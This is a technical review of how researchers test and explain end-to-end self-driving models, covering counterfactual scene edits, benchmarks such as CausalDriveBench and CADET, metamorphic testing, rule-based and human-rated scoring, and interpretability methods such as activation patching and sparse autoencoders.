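Even a perfect model of traffic wouldn't always give one answer. If a bus hid part of the street throughout the recording, there may have been a parked car behind it, or nothing. Zhang and colleagues accept any completion that is consistent with the evidence. The same goes for people's reactions. When the light turns red, the driver ahead might stop or hurry through, and the recording may not be enough to determine which.

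An explanation should report this spread. The engineer can draw many possible states of the world, simulate each one and run the driving model in all of them, with any random noise in the model held fixed. Suppose that in 83 of 100 simulations the car ahead stops at the red light and the ego vehicle plans to stop after 20 m. In the other 17, the car ahead drives through and the ego vehicle follows it for 50 m.

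These plans average about 25 m, which would leave the ego vehicle stopped 5 m past the stop line, but none of the 100 simulations contains such a plan. Picking the most common continuation is less misleading, but it omits the 17 cases an engineer most needs to see, in which the model followed another car through a red light.

The figure of 83% also looks more precise than it is. With 100 simulations, chance alone accounts for an error of about 4 percentage points either way. A second simulator, trained on drivers from another city, might give 60%, and running more simulations won't close that gap. If the engineer has no good reason to trust one simulator more than the other, they should report both figures.

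A conditional explanation is often more useful than either percentage, such as that the model would have stopped at a red light unless the car ahead had driven through. It still describes simulated scenes, but it doesn't depend on how often drivers run red lights, which differs between the two simulators. For the same reason, if the simulated behaviour is plausible, a search that keeps the most dangerous of 16 simulations supports the claim that a collision *could* have happened, but not that one *would* have.

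## Deciding what the car should have done in the altered scene

Suppose an engineer turns a traffic light red, simulates how other road users would react, and finds that the driving model now plans to stop 5 m past the stop line. Comparing this plan with the original shows that the light affected the model. To say that the car should have stopped 5 m sooner, the engineer also needs a reference response.

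Judging whether a model's reaction was right, or training a model on the altered scene, requires a reference response, meaning what the car should have done. Most of the experiments described so far didn't need one, because they only compared a model with itself.

Even then, a full path isn't always necessary. Cercola and colleagues needed only a collision check to find that Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to drive into an obstacle, since no acceptable path goes through it. Roelofs and colleagues could keep the recorded path as their reference because they deleted only road users that hadn't influenced the driver. Edits that should change the path are harder, because someone has to decide how it should change.

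### Why a path is hard to imagine

*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner to choose among 64 candidate paths, each described by eight positions and headings, half a second apart. An annotator writing such a path from scratch would have to supply 24 numbers.

Drivers know when to brake, but they adjust the pedal by feel as the gap closes, and few could say what deceleration they used. Even two experts who agree that the car should stop for a pedestrian could supply different paths. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and one expert has it brake half a second later than the other, but equally hard, it stops 5 m further on.

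There may also be several right answers. A car can wait behind a parked lorry or pull out around it, and the average of those two paths might clip the lorry's corner.

Annotators also see the scene from outside. Zablocki and colleagues point out that in datasets of written reasons for driving decisions, observers rather than the drivers often supplied the reasons afterwards. An annotator who imagines a path for an altered scene is in a similar position, except that there is no driver to ask.

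### CausalDriveBench

Chembu, Rao and colleagues built *CausalDriveBench* from nuScenes recordings to try to supply reference responses on a large scale. It contains 7,285 questions about what affects the ego vehicle and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes.

They sort the visible objects in each scene into three groups.

- An *active* object is one whose removal throughout the last two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's current speed, acceleration or change of heading.
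- A *dormant* object isn't active, but could become active within half a second through one realistic action of its own.
- A *distractor* is neither active nor dormant.

If $G$ is the scene over those two seconds, $G^{-X}$ the same scene without object $X$, and $S$ the resulting state of the ego vehicle, the first definition is

$$\text{active}(X) \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

In their example, the ego vehicle drives towards a green light while a pedestrian stands by the crossing and a car is parked on the shoulder. The light is active, the pedestrian is dormant because she could step out, and the parked car is a distractor.

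The first definition describes an intervention, but nobody can drive through a nuScenes scene again without the pedestrian, so the labels are judgements about what the human driver would have done. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drew a causal graph for each scene, and people reviewed all 3,189 graphs. The reviewers corrected 46%, most often because the model had listed something as a cause that they considered a distractor.

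Two annotators independently labelled 50 scenes. Chembu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for distractors, 0.87 for active objects and 0.63 for dormant ones. Agreement was probably lowest for dormant objects because deciding whether an object is dormant means guessing what a pedestrian might do next.

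Language models wrote the questions from the corrected graphs. In a check of 365 questions, an annotator who couldn't see the official answers disagreed with only three of them. The answers seem reliable if one accepts the definitions.

The reference paths are further removed from human judgement, because language models and software produced them in four steps.

1. A language model decides whether the change should alter the ego vehicle's behaviour at all.
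2. Another works out the new positions and speeds of the road users that the change affects.
3. A third places the ego vehicle at half-second intervals. Software rejects any position that leaves the lane, causes a collision or requires too sudden a change of speed.
4. Software smooths the path and checks it again for collisions and for leaving the road.

The last check rejected 177 of 1,177 paths. A path that passes is possible, but a good driver might not take it. The limits also exclude some good driving. The third step allows the speed to change by at most 1.5 m/s in half a second, or 3 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s needs almost 17 m to stop at that rate, compared with about 6 m in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². If a child runs out 10 m ahead, the right response is an emergency stop, which these reference paths can't include.

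Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models that process images and text. The best was a general-purpose model, Cosmos-Reason-2, which answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 45.8%. The best VLA, ImpromptuVLA-7B, scored 69.3%. Four VLAs scored below chance, possibly in part because answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. Orion, for example, got every multiple-choice question wrong, apparently because the software couldn't read its answers.

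Models that answered the questions better did not drive better. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had a correlation of -0.1 with average error on the unaltered scenes, though with so few models a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest driving error on these scenes, 0.68 m, but came seventh on the questions. Errors on the altered scenes are a more relevant comparison. For the 209 paths that belong to interventions, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.3, so the models that answered better were, if anything, slightly further from the reference.

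Many models hardly reacted to the changes. Orion's path stayed nearly the same in 98.7% of cases, and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. Others reacted too much or in the wrong way. UniDrive-VLA's average error rose from 0.68 m on the original scenes to 2.90 m on the altered ones. WiseAD did best, with 48.7% of its paths changing meaningfully in the right direction.

These results are less damning than they look, because Chembu and colleagues describe the change only in words. The light may be red in the prompt but still green in the camera images. A model that drives on may have processed the prompt correctly but relied on the images, which is probably what a car should do. The test shows whether a written description can change the path, and in VLAs the link between text and path is often weak. To find out whether the same model would run a real red light, researchers need to change the images.

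### Physics as a substitute for labels

Another approach is to ask whether an object could matter, given where it is and how it is moving. Many end-to-end planners represent each detected road user or map element by an internal vector called an object query. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deletes the queries for road users and other objects one at a time, measures how much the plan changes, and compares this change with a score for whether the object could physically affect the car.

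Let $Q$ be the set of queries, $e$ the ego status and $f_{\setminus i}$ the planner with query $i$ blanked out. The change in the plan, and the influence derived from it, are

$$r_i = \lVert f(Q, e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q, e) \rVert_2, \qquad \tilde{I}_i = \frac{r_i}{\max_j r_j}$$

so the most influential object in a scene always has an influence of 1. The physical score is

$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i$$

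Here $c_i$ is the detector's confidence that the object exists. The overlap $\pi_i$ measures how much of the object, or of its predicted movement, lies in the strip of road the ego vehicle is about to use. The urgency $\tau_i$ rises towards 1 as the time to a collision falls towards zero. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the type of object; for example, it is higher for pedestrians.

An object is suspicious if it has a large influence and a low physical score:

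$$\text{PCR}_i = \tilde{I}_i\,(1 - \rho_i)\,(1 + \lambda \sigma_i)$$

PCR stands for physics-grounded causal reliance. The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between conditions such as rain and night. Here $\sigma_i$ measures the variation and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This variation can't be measured from a single frame, so in that case the factor is 1. CADET sets PCR to 0 for objects with $\rho_i$ of at least 0.6 and flags those with a PCR above 0.5.

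Guo and colleagues first tried this on 400 artificial scenes, with a simple planner they programmed to make two mistakes. It brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunshine. The table shows the average values for each type of object and the resulting PCR.

| Object | Influence | Physical score | PCR from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0 (above the limit) |
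| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0 (above the limit) |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The billboard's average is low because the planner ignores billboards at night and in the rain. Overall, CADET found the planted mistakes with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a simpler rule that flags every object with a large influence. The simpler rule found slightly more of the mistakes, but it also flagged the vehicles and pedestrians that the planner was right to brake for.

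This shows that the formula works when its main assumption is true. Guo and colleagues built the scenes so that stationary objects well away from the car's path are irrelevant, and the physical score is based on the same assumption. The experiment can't show how often that assumption holds on a real street.

They also ran CADET on SparseDrive, a planner trained on real recordings, using 81 frames from nuScenes. Deleting an object with a high physical score changed the plan by 4.6% on average, compared with 0.5% for an object with a low score (a ratio of about 9.5 before rounding), so the planner mostly reacts to objects that could matter.

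In each frame, Guo and colleagues also picked out the most influential object with a low physical score. Deleting it changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant object. They see this as evidence that the planner sometimes relies heavily on irrelevant objects. But each frame has about 50 queries, mostly for objects with low scores, and the largest of many small effects will always be well above their average, so the comparison makes SparseDrive look worse than it probably is.

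Guo and colleagues warn against tests that a method passes by construction. They repair a planner by masking the flagged queries and planning again. One obvious test of such a repair is to delete every object with a low physical score and check that the plan stays the same. A crude repair that masks all low-scoring objects will always pass, because it has already removed everything the test deletes. That repair got a perfect stability score of 1.00 on all four artificial planners, while masking 67% of the objects.

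A fairer test inserts a new irrelevant object and compares the repaired planner's plans with and without it. On this test, CADET raised the stability of the planner with the two planted mistakes from 0.82 to 0.97 while masking only 13% of the objects. The crude repair still scored 0.99, so a stability score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the repair removed. For SparseDrive, Guo and colleagues had no objects they knew to be irrelevant, so they had to use the flawed test. They describe the small improvement they found, from 0.887 to 0.896, as an upper bound.

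### Causes off the car's path

The physical score is too low when an object matters without being in the way. For example, a police officer might stand on the kerb with a raised hand. The officer isn't moving and is outside the strip of road the car is about to use, so $\pi$ and $\tau$ are both close to 0. The higher weight for pedestrians doesn't help, because it multiplies a number close to 0. If the planner stops because of the officer, the influence may be 1, which makes the PCR about 1 too. CADET would flag a correct stop as a mistake, and the repaired planner would drive on.

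A parked van that might hide a child causes the same problem. A careful driver slows down because someone could run out from behind it, although the van itself is no danger. The detector can't see a hidden child, so the van is the only evidence of the risk. *CausalDriveBench* doesn't count such a van as dormant either, because it considers only visible objects and what they might do themselves. The van would be labelled active if the recorded driver had slowed down or moved over for it, and a distractor otherwise.

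Software in CausalDriveBench automatically labels road users behind the ego vehicle as distractors, because they rarely affect how it drives forwards. An ambulance approaching from behind would therefore be labelled a distractor unless a reviewer noticed and changed the label.

Engineers could add exceptions for police officers, parked vans and ambulances. But writing that list is a form of annotation, and any cause missing from it would still count as irrelevant.

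CADET is therefore more useful for finding reactions worth inspecting than for deciding whether they are wrong. If it flags a police officer, an engineer will see the problem as soon as they look at the image. But an object it doesn't flag may still deserve attention. Like the ADE, $r_i$ doesn't show how the plan changed, so a planner that speeds up towards a pedestrian in its path also gets a PCR of 0.

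Researchers disagree even about whether a car should react to a pedestrian on the pavement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* shows an edit that adds a pedestrian to the right-hand pavement, away from the car's intended path, and classes the edit as a failure because the pedestrian is irrelevant to the driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the car to slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. Either could be right, depending on how close the pedestrian is and which way they are facing.

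### Metamorphic relations

The rule about the roadside pedestrian is a metamorphic relation. It states how the outputs for two inputs should be related, without stating the right output for either. If $v$ is the planned speed, adding a pedestrian should give

$$v(x') < v(x)$$

while an edit that shouldn't matter should leave the output within some margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

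This requires much less annotation, because one relation can apply to thousands of scenes. It also relies on knowledge people already have. Few drivers could give the right speed for a wet road, but nearly all would say it is lower than for a dry one.

DeepTest (Tian et al., 2018) is an early example for neural driving systems. As Zablocki and colleagues describe it, Tian's team changed the brightness and contrast of images, rotated the camera view and added rain or fog. The driving model's output was wrong for many altered images, and retraining the model on such images improved its accuracy. Changing the brightness shouldn't change the steering, so the original steering angle can be the reference for the altered image.

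Newer tools can make more specific changes. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to pick a relation that suits the ego vehicle's current speed and steering, since a stopped car can't slow down for a pedestrian. An image generator then adds or replaces an object, and a video generator extends the altered image into a consistent sequence.

A relation can be wrong in other scenes too. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing* includes a relation that says a car avoiding an obstacle should keep the same steering when more road users appear. If one appears in the gap the car was steering into, keeping the same steering would cause a crash. An engineer who finds a violation therefore has to check whether the model or the relation is wrong.

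The margin $\varepsilon$ is also hard to choose. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) narrows the lane while keeping its direction and requires the output to stay within an error margin. If the margin is too small, harmless variation counts as a failure, and if it is too large, a car can drift towards the kerb and still pass the test. Control edits can help set the margin. If repainting empty pavement moves the plan by up to 0.6 m, a margin of 0.3 m will produce false alarms.

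Passing such a test doesn't show that the car's response was strong enough, or that its original response was right. A car that slows from 50 to 49 km/h for a pedestrian in its lane satisfies the first relation but still hits the pedestrian. A model that runs a red light in sunshine and again in rain satisfies the second. Metamorphic relations are still good for finding faults in large numbers of scenes.

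### Rule-based scores

Software can also use rules to score a single path directly. NAVSIM's second version, for example, uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). *NTR* (2026) lists its terms, which cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction, running red lights, progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. Software can calculate these for any path, even one no human has driven, if it knows the road layout, the traffic lights and where other road users will be.

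This makes rules attractive for training. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* addresses the problem that each recorded scene has only one human path. It constructs alternative paths in the same scene and uses software to score them on six criteria, so that a planner can learn from failed paths as well as successful ones. The same method could score paths in an altered scene.

However, EPDMS still depends partly on the human driver. As *MomADv2* (2026) explains, it ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This makes sense for recorded scenes, where a driver may have had to cross a lane line to pass a parked lorry. But if an engineer deletes the lorry, the score would still not penalise a planner for crossing the line, even though there is no longer a reason to cross it. If the engineer instead adds a lorry to an empty lane, the score would penalise a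 planner for sensibly crossing the line to pass it, because the recorded driver didn't cross.

The rules also penalise good driving. *DriveCritic* (2025) found that NAVSIM's trained human drivers score almost perfectly on the safety terms but lose points for lane keeping and progress. The lane-keeping rule fails any car that stays more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. Good drivers sometimes move over to give someone room, or hold back as a precaution, and both lower their score.

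*DriveJudge* (2026) measured how well such scores match human preferences between two paths. EPDMS agreed with people 56.5% of the time, little better than chance, while distance from the recorded human path agreed 70.5% of the time. Altered scenes have no recorded path, so the distance measure can't be used for them. DriveJudge's own method, in which a model that reads images and text can use the rules as tools, agreed with people more often than either measure.

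*Improving While Deployed* (2026) compares ways of choosing among 133 candidate paths. Over six seconds, the closest candidate was on average 0.33 m from the expert's path, compared with 3.76 m for a rule-based choice and 5.00 m for a random one. The rules don't identify what the expert would do, though the path they select may still be perfectly good, since the expert's isn't the only acceptable one.

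Rules are most useful for eliminating paths. If the simulated scene is accurate, we can use them to show that a path runs a red light or hits a cyclist, but not that a remaining path is the one a good driver would have chosen.

### Ratings by people

People probably find it easier to grade a path than to draw one. Waymo uses grading for *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of rare and difficult scenes. Trained raters see candidate paths drawn into a scene, select three that differ from one another, and grade each. They deduct points for violations and can deduct more if a path has several.

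Software can then score a new path without asking the raters again, as *MTR-VP* (2025) describes. The grades run from 0 to 10, and at least one path in each scene has a grade above 6. The software compares the new path with the rated ones at the three- and five-second marks. If the new path is close enough to a rated path, both along the road and sideways, it receives that path's grade. The permitted distance grows with speed.

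This allows for several right answers. If the raters give a 9 to waiting behind the lorry and an 8 to pulling out around it, a planner can do either and score well. The weakness is that a path far from all three rated paths receives a 4, whether it is a clever solution or leads into a wall. It can therefore score higher than a path that the raters recognised as dangerous and graded 2.

Waymo's raters graded recorded scenes, but they could grade altered ones in the same way. An engineer would have to show them the altered scene, including how everyone else reacts, and candidate paths suited to it. The candidates should include both the planner's original plan and its new one, so that raters judge the actual change in behaviour. Their grades would show which of the two plans experts preferred in that scene. But every new edit would require new ratings, and the grades would be only as reliable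 as the simulation the raters watched.

### DriveFoundry

Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026) combines several of these standards. For each scene, it stores the recorded path and alternatives that nobody drove. It uses rules, simulation or human reviewers to judge how the alternatives would have turned out, and records the source of each judgement. The judgements cover safety, comfort, efficiency, compliance with traffic rules and whether the car follows its route. Xiaomi leaves uncertain judgements out of the training data, which is sensible, but scenes that experts find hard to judge are often the ones where an engineer most needs a reference.

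DriveFoundry also has a better definition of relevance than whether an object is in the way. A factor matters if changing it alters whether an action is allowed, or how much better one allowed action is than another. With $A(h)$ as the set of allowed actions in the original scene and $A(\tilde{h})$ as the set in the altered one, the first part is

$$\Delta^{\text{feas}}(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \in A(h)] - \mathbf{1}[a \in A(\tilde{h})]$$

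where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the original scene has a police officer with a raised hand and the altered scene doesn't, driving on is forbidden in the first and allowed in the second. The result is -1, so the officer matters despite standing on the kerb. The parked van fits the second part, because it makes slowing down more valuable compared with keeping the same speed. The definition doesn't remove the need for annotation, since someone still has to know which actions are allowed and how good they are.

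Xiaomi also tested whether its driving model, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, can answer questions about altered scenes. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the questions and reference answers, and people corrected the mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B then marked Xiaomi-Drive-o1's answers against the corrected ones, and the average score was 61.1 out of 100. This single figure is hard to interpret, particularly because the same language model wrote the questions and marked the answers.

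Some questions are harder than they first appear, such as whether the car could stop yielding if the pedestrian ahead had finished crossing. Xiaomi-Drive-o1 answered that it couldn't, because another pedestrian was waiting behind the first. This is another case of redundant causes. A person can correct such an answer far more easily than they can draw a path for the car. But the corrected answer shows only that the car should still yield, not where it should stop or how hard it should brake. It also doesn't show whether Xiaomi-Drive-o1 would yield if the first pedestrian disappeared from its camera images.

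## Intervening on internal features and training data

Editing a scene can show that a red light makes a driving model stop, but not how the light's effect travels through the network. It also requires a convincing image of a red light. Researchers can instead leave the scene alone and change the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next. They can overwrite some of these activations, let the remaining layers run as usual and see whether the driving plan changes.

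### Reading information and altering it

Reading activations is easier than altering them. The usual tool for reading them is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and learns to predict something about the scene, such as whether it contains a pedestrian. If the probe works on new scenes, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, made sets of CARLA images that differed in only one respect and trained probes on small models that answer questions about images. The probes easily detected whether a road user was present, but often failed to detect which way it was facing. Sometimes the model answered a question wrongly even though the probe got it right.

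VLAs that control robot arms show a similar gap between the information in their activations and their behavior. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used late activations to identify which kind of prompt a robot had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told one model *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to alter it. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, did this with driving models that take structured scenes as input. They trained probes to predict which cell of an 8 by 8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. A linear probe has a list of weights $w$ for each cell, and adding these weights to the vehicle's activations $g$ makes the probe more likely to predict that cell:

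$$g' = g + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Jeon and colleagues either moved the predicted vehicle into the ego vehicle's path or corrected a wrong prediction. The ego vehicle's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for a trajectory predictor.

So these networks seem to use their predictions of other vehicles. However, Jeon and colleagues read the ego plan with a second probe instead of recording what the car did, and a change in the probe's reading may not change the steering or braking.

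### Activation patching

Pushing activations along a probe's weights only makes sense if the network uses the same direction as the probe. Activation patching avoids this assumption by copying real activations from one run into another. For example, an engineer runs the model on the same scene with a green light and with a red light, then repeats the green run but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the red run.

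*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) expresses the result as a fraction of the full change. For a planned distance $M$, this is

$$E = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{green}}}{M_{\text{red}} - M_{\text{green}}}$$

In the earlier junction example, the car planned to drive 50 m at the green light and 35 m when only the light changed. If a patch reduces the planned distance at the green light to 38 m, $E$ is 12/15, or 0.8. The values of $E$ for different layers needn't add up to 1, because the same information passes through one layer after another.

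*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patching result holds only for the kind of input tested, and recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. Patching is also slow because, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, every layer and position needs its own run. The language part of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 has 36 layers and 3,006 positions, so a complete search would take over 108,000 runs for one pair of scenes.

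The choice of layer also matters. Grant and colleagues recorded a robot model's activations during one task and injected them while it attempted another. The robot followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm after the recording, and the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements to fixed coordinates rather than a representation of the task. But they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, leaving little computation to take the new scene into account. A patch that close to the output will replay the old movement almost regardless of what the earlier layers represent. Their edits to the part that processes images and text are better evidence. In four of five models, these edits made the robot choose the right goal without any instruction,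 while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not.

For driving models, the closest work compares activations without patching them. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) erased about 3,000 objects, one at a time, from images of 210 nuScenes scenes and recorded how Alpamayo 1's activations changed. In the language part of the model, the changes were negligible up to about layer 15 and then grew, most for buses. In about 17% of cases, the activations at the last position before the action expert hardly changed, but the model's path did.

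Panda and colleagues infer that some influence bypasses that position. This is possible, but some of these cases may be noise, because only 5.7% of objects kept their rank by influence when the researchers changed the random seed. They acknowledge that their tools can't identify which computations cause the change in the path. Patching the positions they suspect would be a direct test.

### Sparse autoencoders

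A patch copies everything in a set of activations, so it can locate the effect of a red light, but it doesn't separate the light from the rest of the scene. Looking at single activations rarely helps, because one activation often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks have to represent more things than they have activations, so they represent each thing with a combination of activations.

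A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features", each with its own direction. If $\tilde{x}$ is the list of activations after centring and scaling, then

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x},\, k)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative score with zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to produce $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices to bring $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $\tilde{x}$. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent a pattern that recurs in the data, even though training uses no feature labels.

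To steer the driving model, an engineer changes one feature $i$ and leaves the others alone:

$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a typical size for that feature and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The decoder turns the altered features back into activations, from which the rest of the driving model computes a plan.

### Features of a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues applied this method to a planner they built for the purpose. The planner receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route intent (straight, left or right). It turns the past motion and intent into a list of 384 numbers, called the query, and four successive blocks add information from the image to the query. The planner then generates 50 possible paths from the final query and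 picks the one it scores best.

This design suits the experiment because the image can affect the plan only through the query. The planner is also competitive, with an average error of 1.40 m on Waymo's collection of rare scenes, compared with 1.49 m for DrivoR.

The autoencoder has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active at once. Grant and colleagues used at least four times as many features as activations, so some of the features here may still combine several concepts. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The groups identified the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, but this is a weak test because the intent is one of the planner's inputs.

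Gagvani and colleagues therefore measured how much the features depend on the image. They ran 9,000 images with each of the three intents and two past motions, one stationary and one at a steady 5.96 m/s.

| Source of variation in the features | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Combinations that include the image | 18.5% |
| Combination of intent and past motion | 16.9% |

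The features clearly don't just copy the intent and the past motion. But the shares of the variation depend on the values the researchers chose, and a wider range of speeds would probably have increased the share for past motion. Some combinations were also incoherent, such as the view from a car waiting at a red light paired with a history of steady driving. And a small share of the variation can matter a great deal if it includes the feature that makes the car stop.

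Next, they ran the planner on edited images. The main edits turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and added 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians. In one scene, a red light strongly changed a few features, and the planner came to a full stop instead of driving on. In another, a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path. A third edit added a stop sign in an odd place but also deleted parked cars, so the sign may not have caused the change in the features.

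### Comparing edits with steering

If a feature responds to red lights and also makes the car brake, amplifying it should increase braking. Gagvani and colleagues tested this on the most responsive features. They measured how much each feature changed when they added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian, and how much braking changed when they amplified the feature directly.

The sign of a feature's response to the edit matched the sign of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect. This agreement is better described as weak, though Gagvani and colleagues call it consistently positive but moderate. An engineer who sees a feature activate at a red light still knows very little about whether it makes the car brake.

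A feature's activity in ordinary scenes did not reliably predict its steering effect either. Whether a feature tended to be active when the car braked predicted the direction of its steering effect in 56.7% of cases. For path curvature, the figure was 40.3%, which is worse than guessing.

There are several possible reasons. A feature may represent the light without contributing to the decision to brake, or it may work only together with other features. The two measurements also come from different scenes, because the researchers amplified each feature in the scenes where it was naturally most active. Testing a feature's role more directly would mean running the planner on the image with the red light, but setting a few features back to their values for the green light. If the car then drives on, those features transmitted the light's effect. (Setting the whole query back would prove nothing,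 since the plan depends on the image only through the query.)

Despite the weak agreement, amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. But all of these tests compare single plans, so they don't show what would happen if a steered car kept driving. Gagvani and colleagues also list the single camera and the imperfect image edits as limitations.

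The features also helped to correct the planner's scores. A small extra network that used them for this reduced the error of the chosen path by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% when it received the original query instead. The planner's scorer already had that query, so the 2.74% reduction is another case of a network not fully using information it contains.

Steering can be much more precise when the target is simple. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) computed the typical difference between the activations for fast and slow vehicles in networks that forecast traffic. Adding this difference with a strength of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%. However, the intervention altered the part of the network that processes past motion, which is close to giving the network a record of slower past motion. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (Häon, Stocking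 and colleagues, 2025) similarly changed a robot arm's speed and how high it lifted by fixing the values of selected neurons. Speed is easier to steer than a response to red lights because the network has to represent speed in nearly every scene.

### The three obstacles inside the network

Internal edits don't require a convincing image, but they can still be unrealistic because an engineer can set activations to values that no scene would produce. The resulting plan may then reveal little about how the model normally works, as with an adversarial perturbation.

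Even a small error in reconstructing a model's activations can make it fail. Grant and colleagues replaced a robot model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, without steering the model. The reconstruction accounted for over 95% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. They had averaged the activations over the 50 positions that encode a movement, which erased the differences between its stages. When they reconstructed each position separately, the robot succeeded 81% of the time.

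The unsteered reconstruction is thus a necessary control, like the rerendered original in an image experiment. Gagvani and colleagues measured their steering effects against it. In robots, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) adds another check by comparing steered activations with those from successful runs. But it plots only the two directions that best separate success from failure, so the steered activations could still be abnormal in other directions.

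Coherence is a problem because features depend on one another. Amplifying a feature for red lights while leaving the features for moving traffic unchanged has the same problem as editing only the light in the input. Features can also be redundant causes. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they examined.

**Annotation** is a problem here too, because the features need names. The object queries that CADET deletes belong to objects the planner has detected, but an autoencoder's features are only numbered. Someone has to look at the scenes where a feature is active and decide what they have in common. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) speeds this up by having people label a sample of features and training a classifier to label the rest, but any mistakes in the sample then spread to the other labels.

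A feature's name can be wrong even when it fits those scenes. Feature 137 belongs to the group for fast straight driving, but it makes the planner brake. Taş and Wagner's direction for speed is only about 11 degrees from their direction for turning a pedestrian into a vehicle, so adding one is nearly the same as adding the other. A forecast that speeds up as expected doesn't show which of the two the researcher changed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that, in steering generally, edits with equal effects on the output need not identify a single internal representation.

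### Removing experiences from the training log

Editing a model's internal features can show which ones make a car brake, but not how the model came to have them. To study that, researchers can intervene on the training data. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this with an agent that learned to drive in CARLA by trial and error, with some help from a rule-based teacher. They asked whether the agent's decisions depend on its bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

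The agent is not a neural network. It describes each situation by seven coarse features, such as speed and position in the lane, and looks up the value of nine possible actions in a table. After each step in training, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward or penalty and $s'$ the next situation. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and $\gamma$ is the weight given to later rewards. If the step ends the episode, the update omits the term for $s'$.

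Irfan and colleagues logged every update and replayed the log in three ways. They kept all the updates, left out the bad experiences, or kept those experiences but removed their penalties. The full task was a 232 m loop with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian. The table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal for the three training stages where the results clearly differed.

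| Training stage | Full log | Without bad experiences | Without their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In two of these stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the experiences altogether. Without its penalty, a risky action can look attractive because it still earns a reward for progress.

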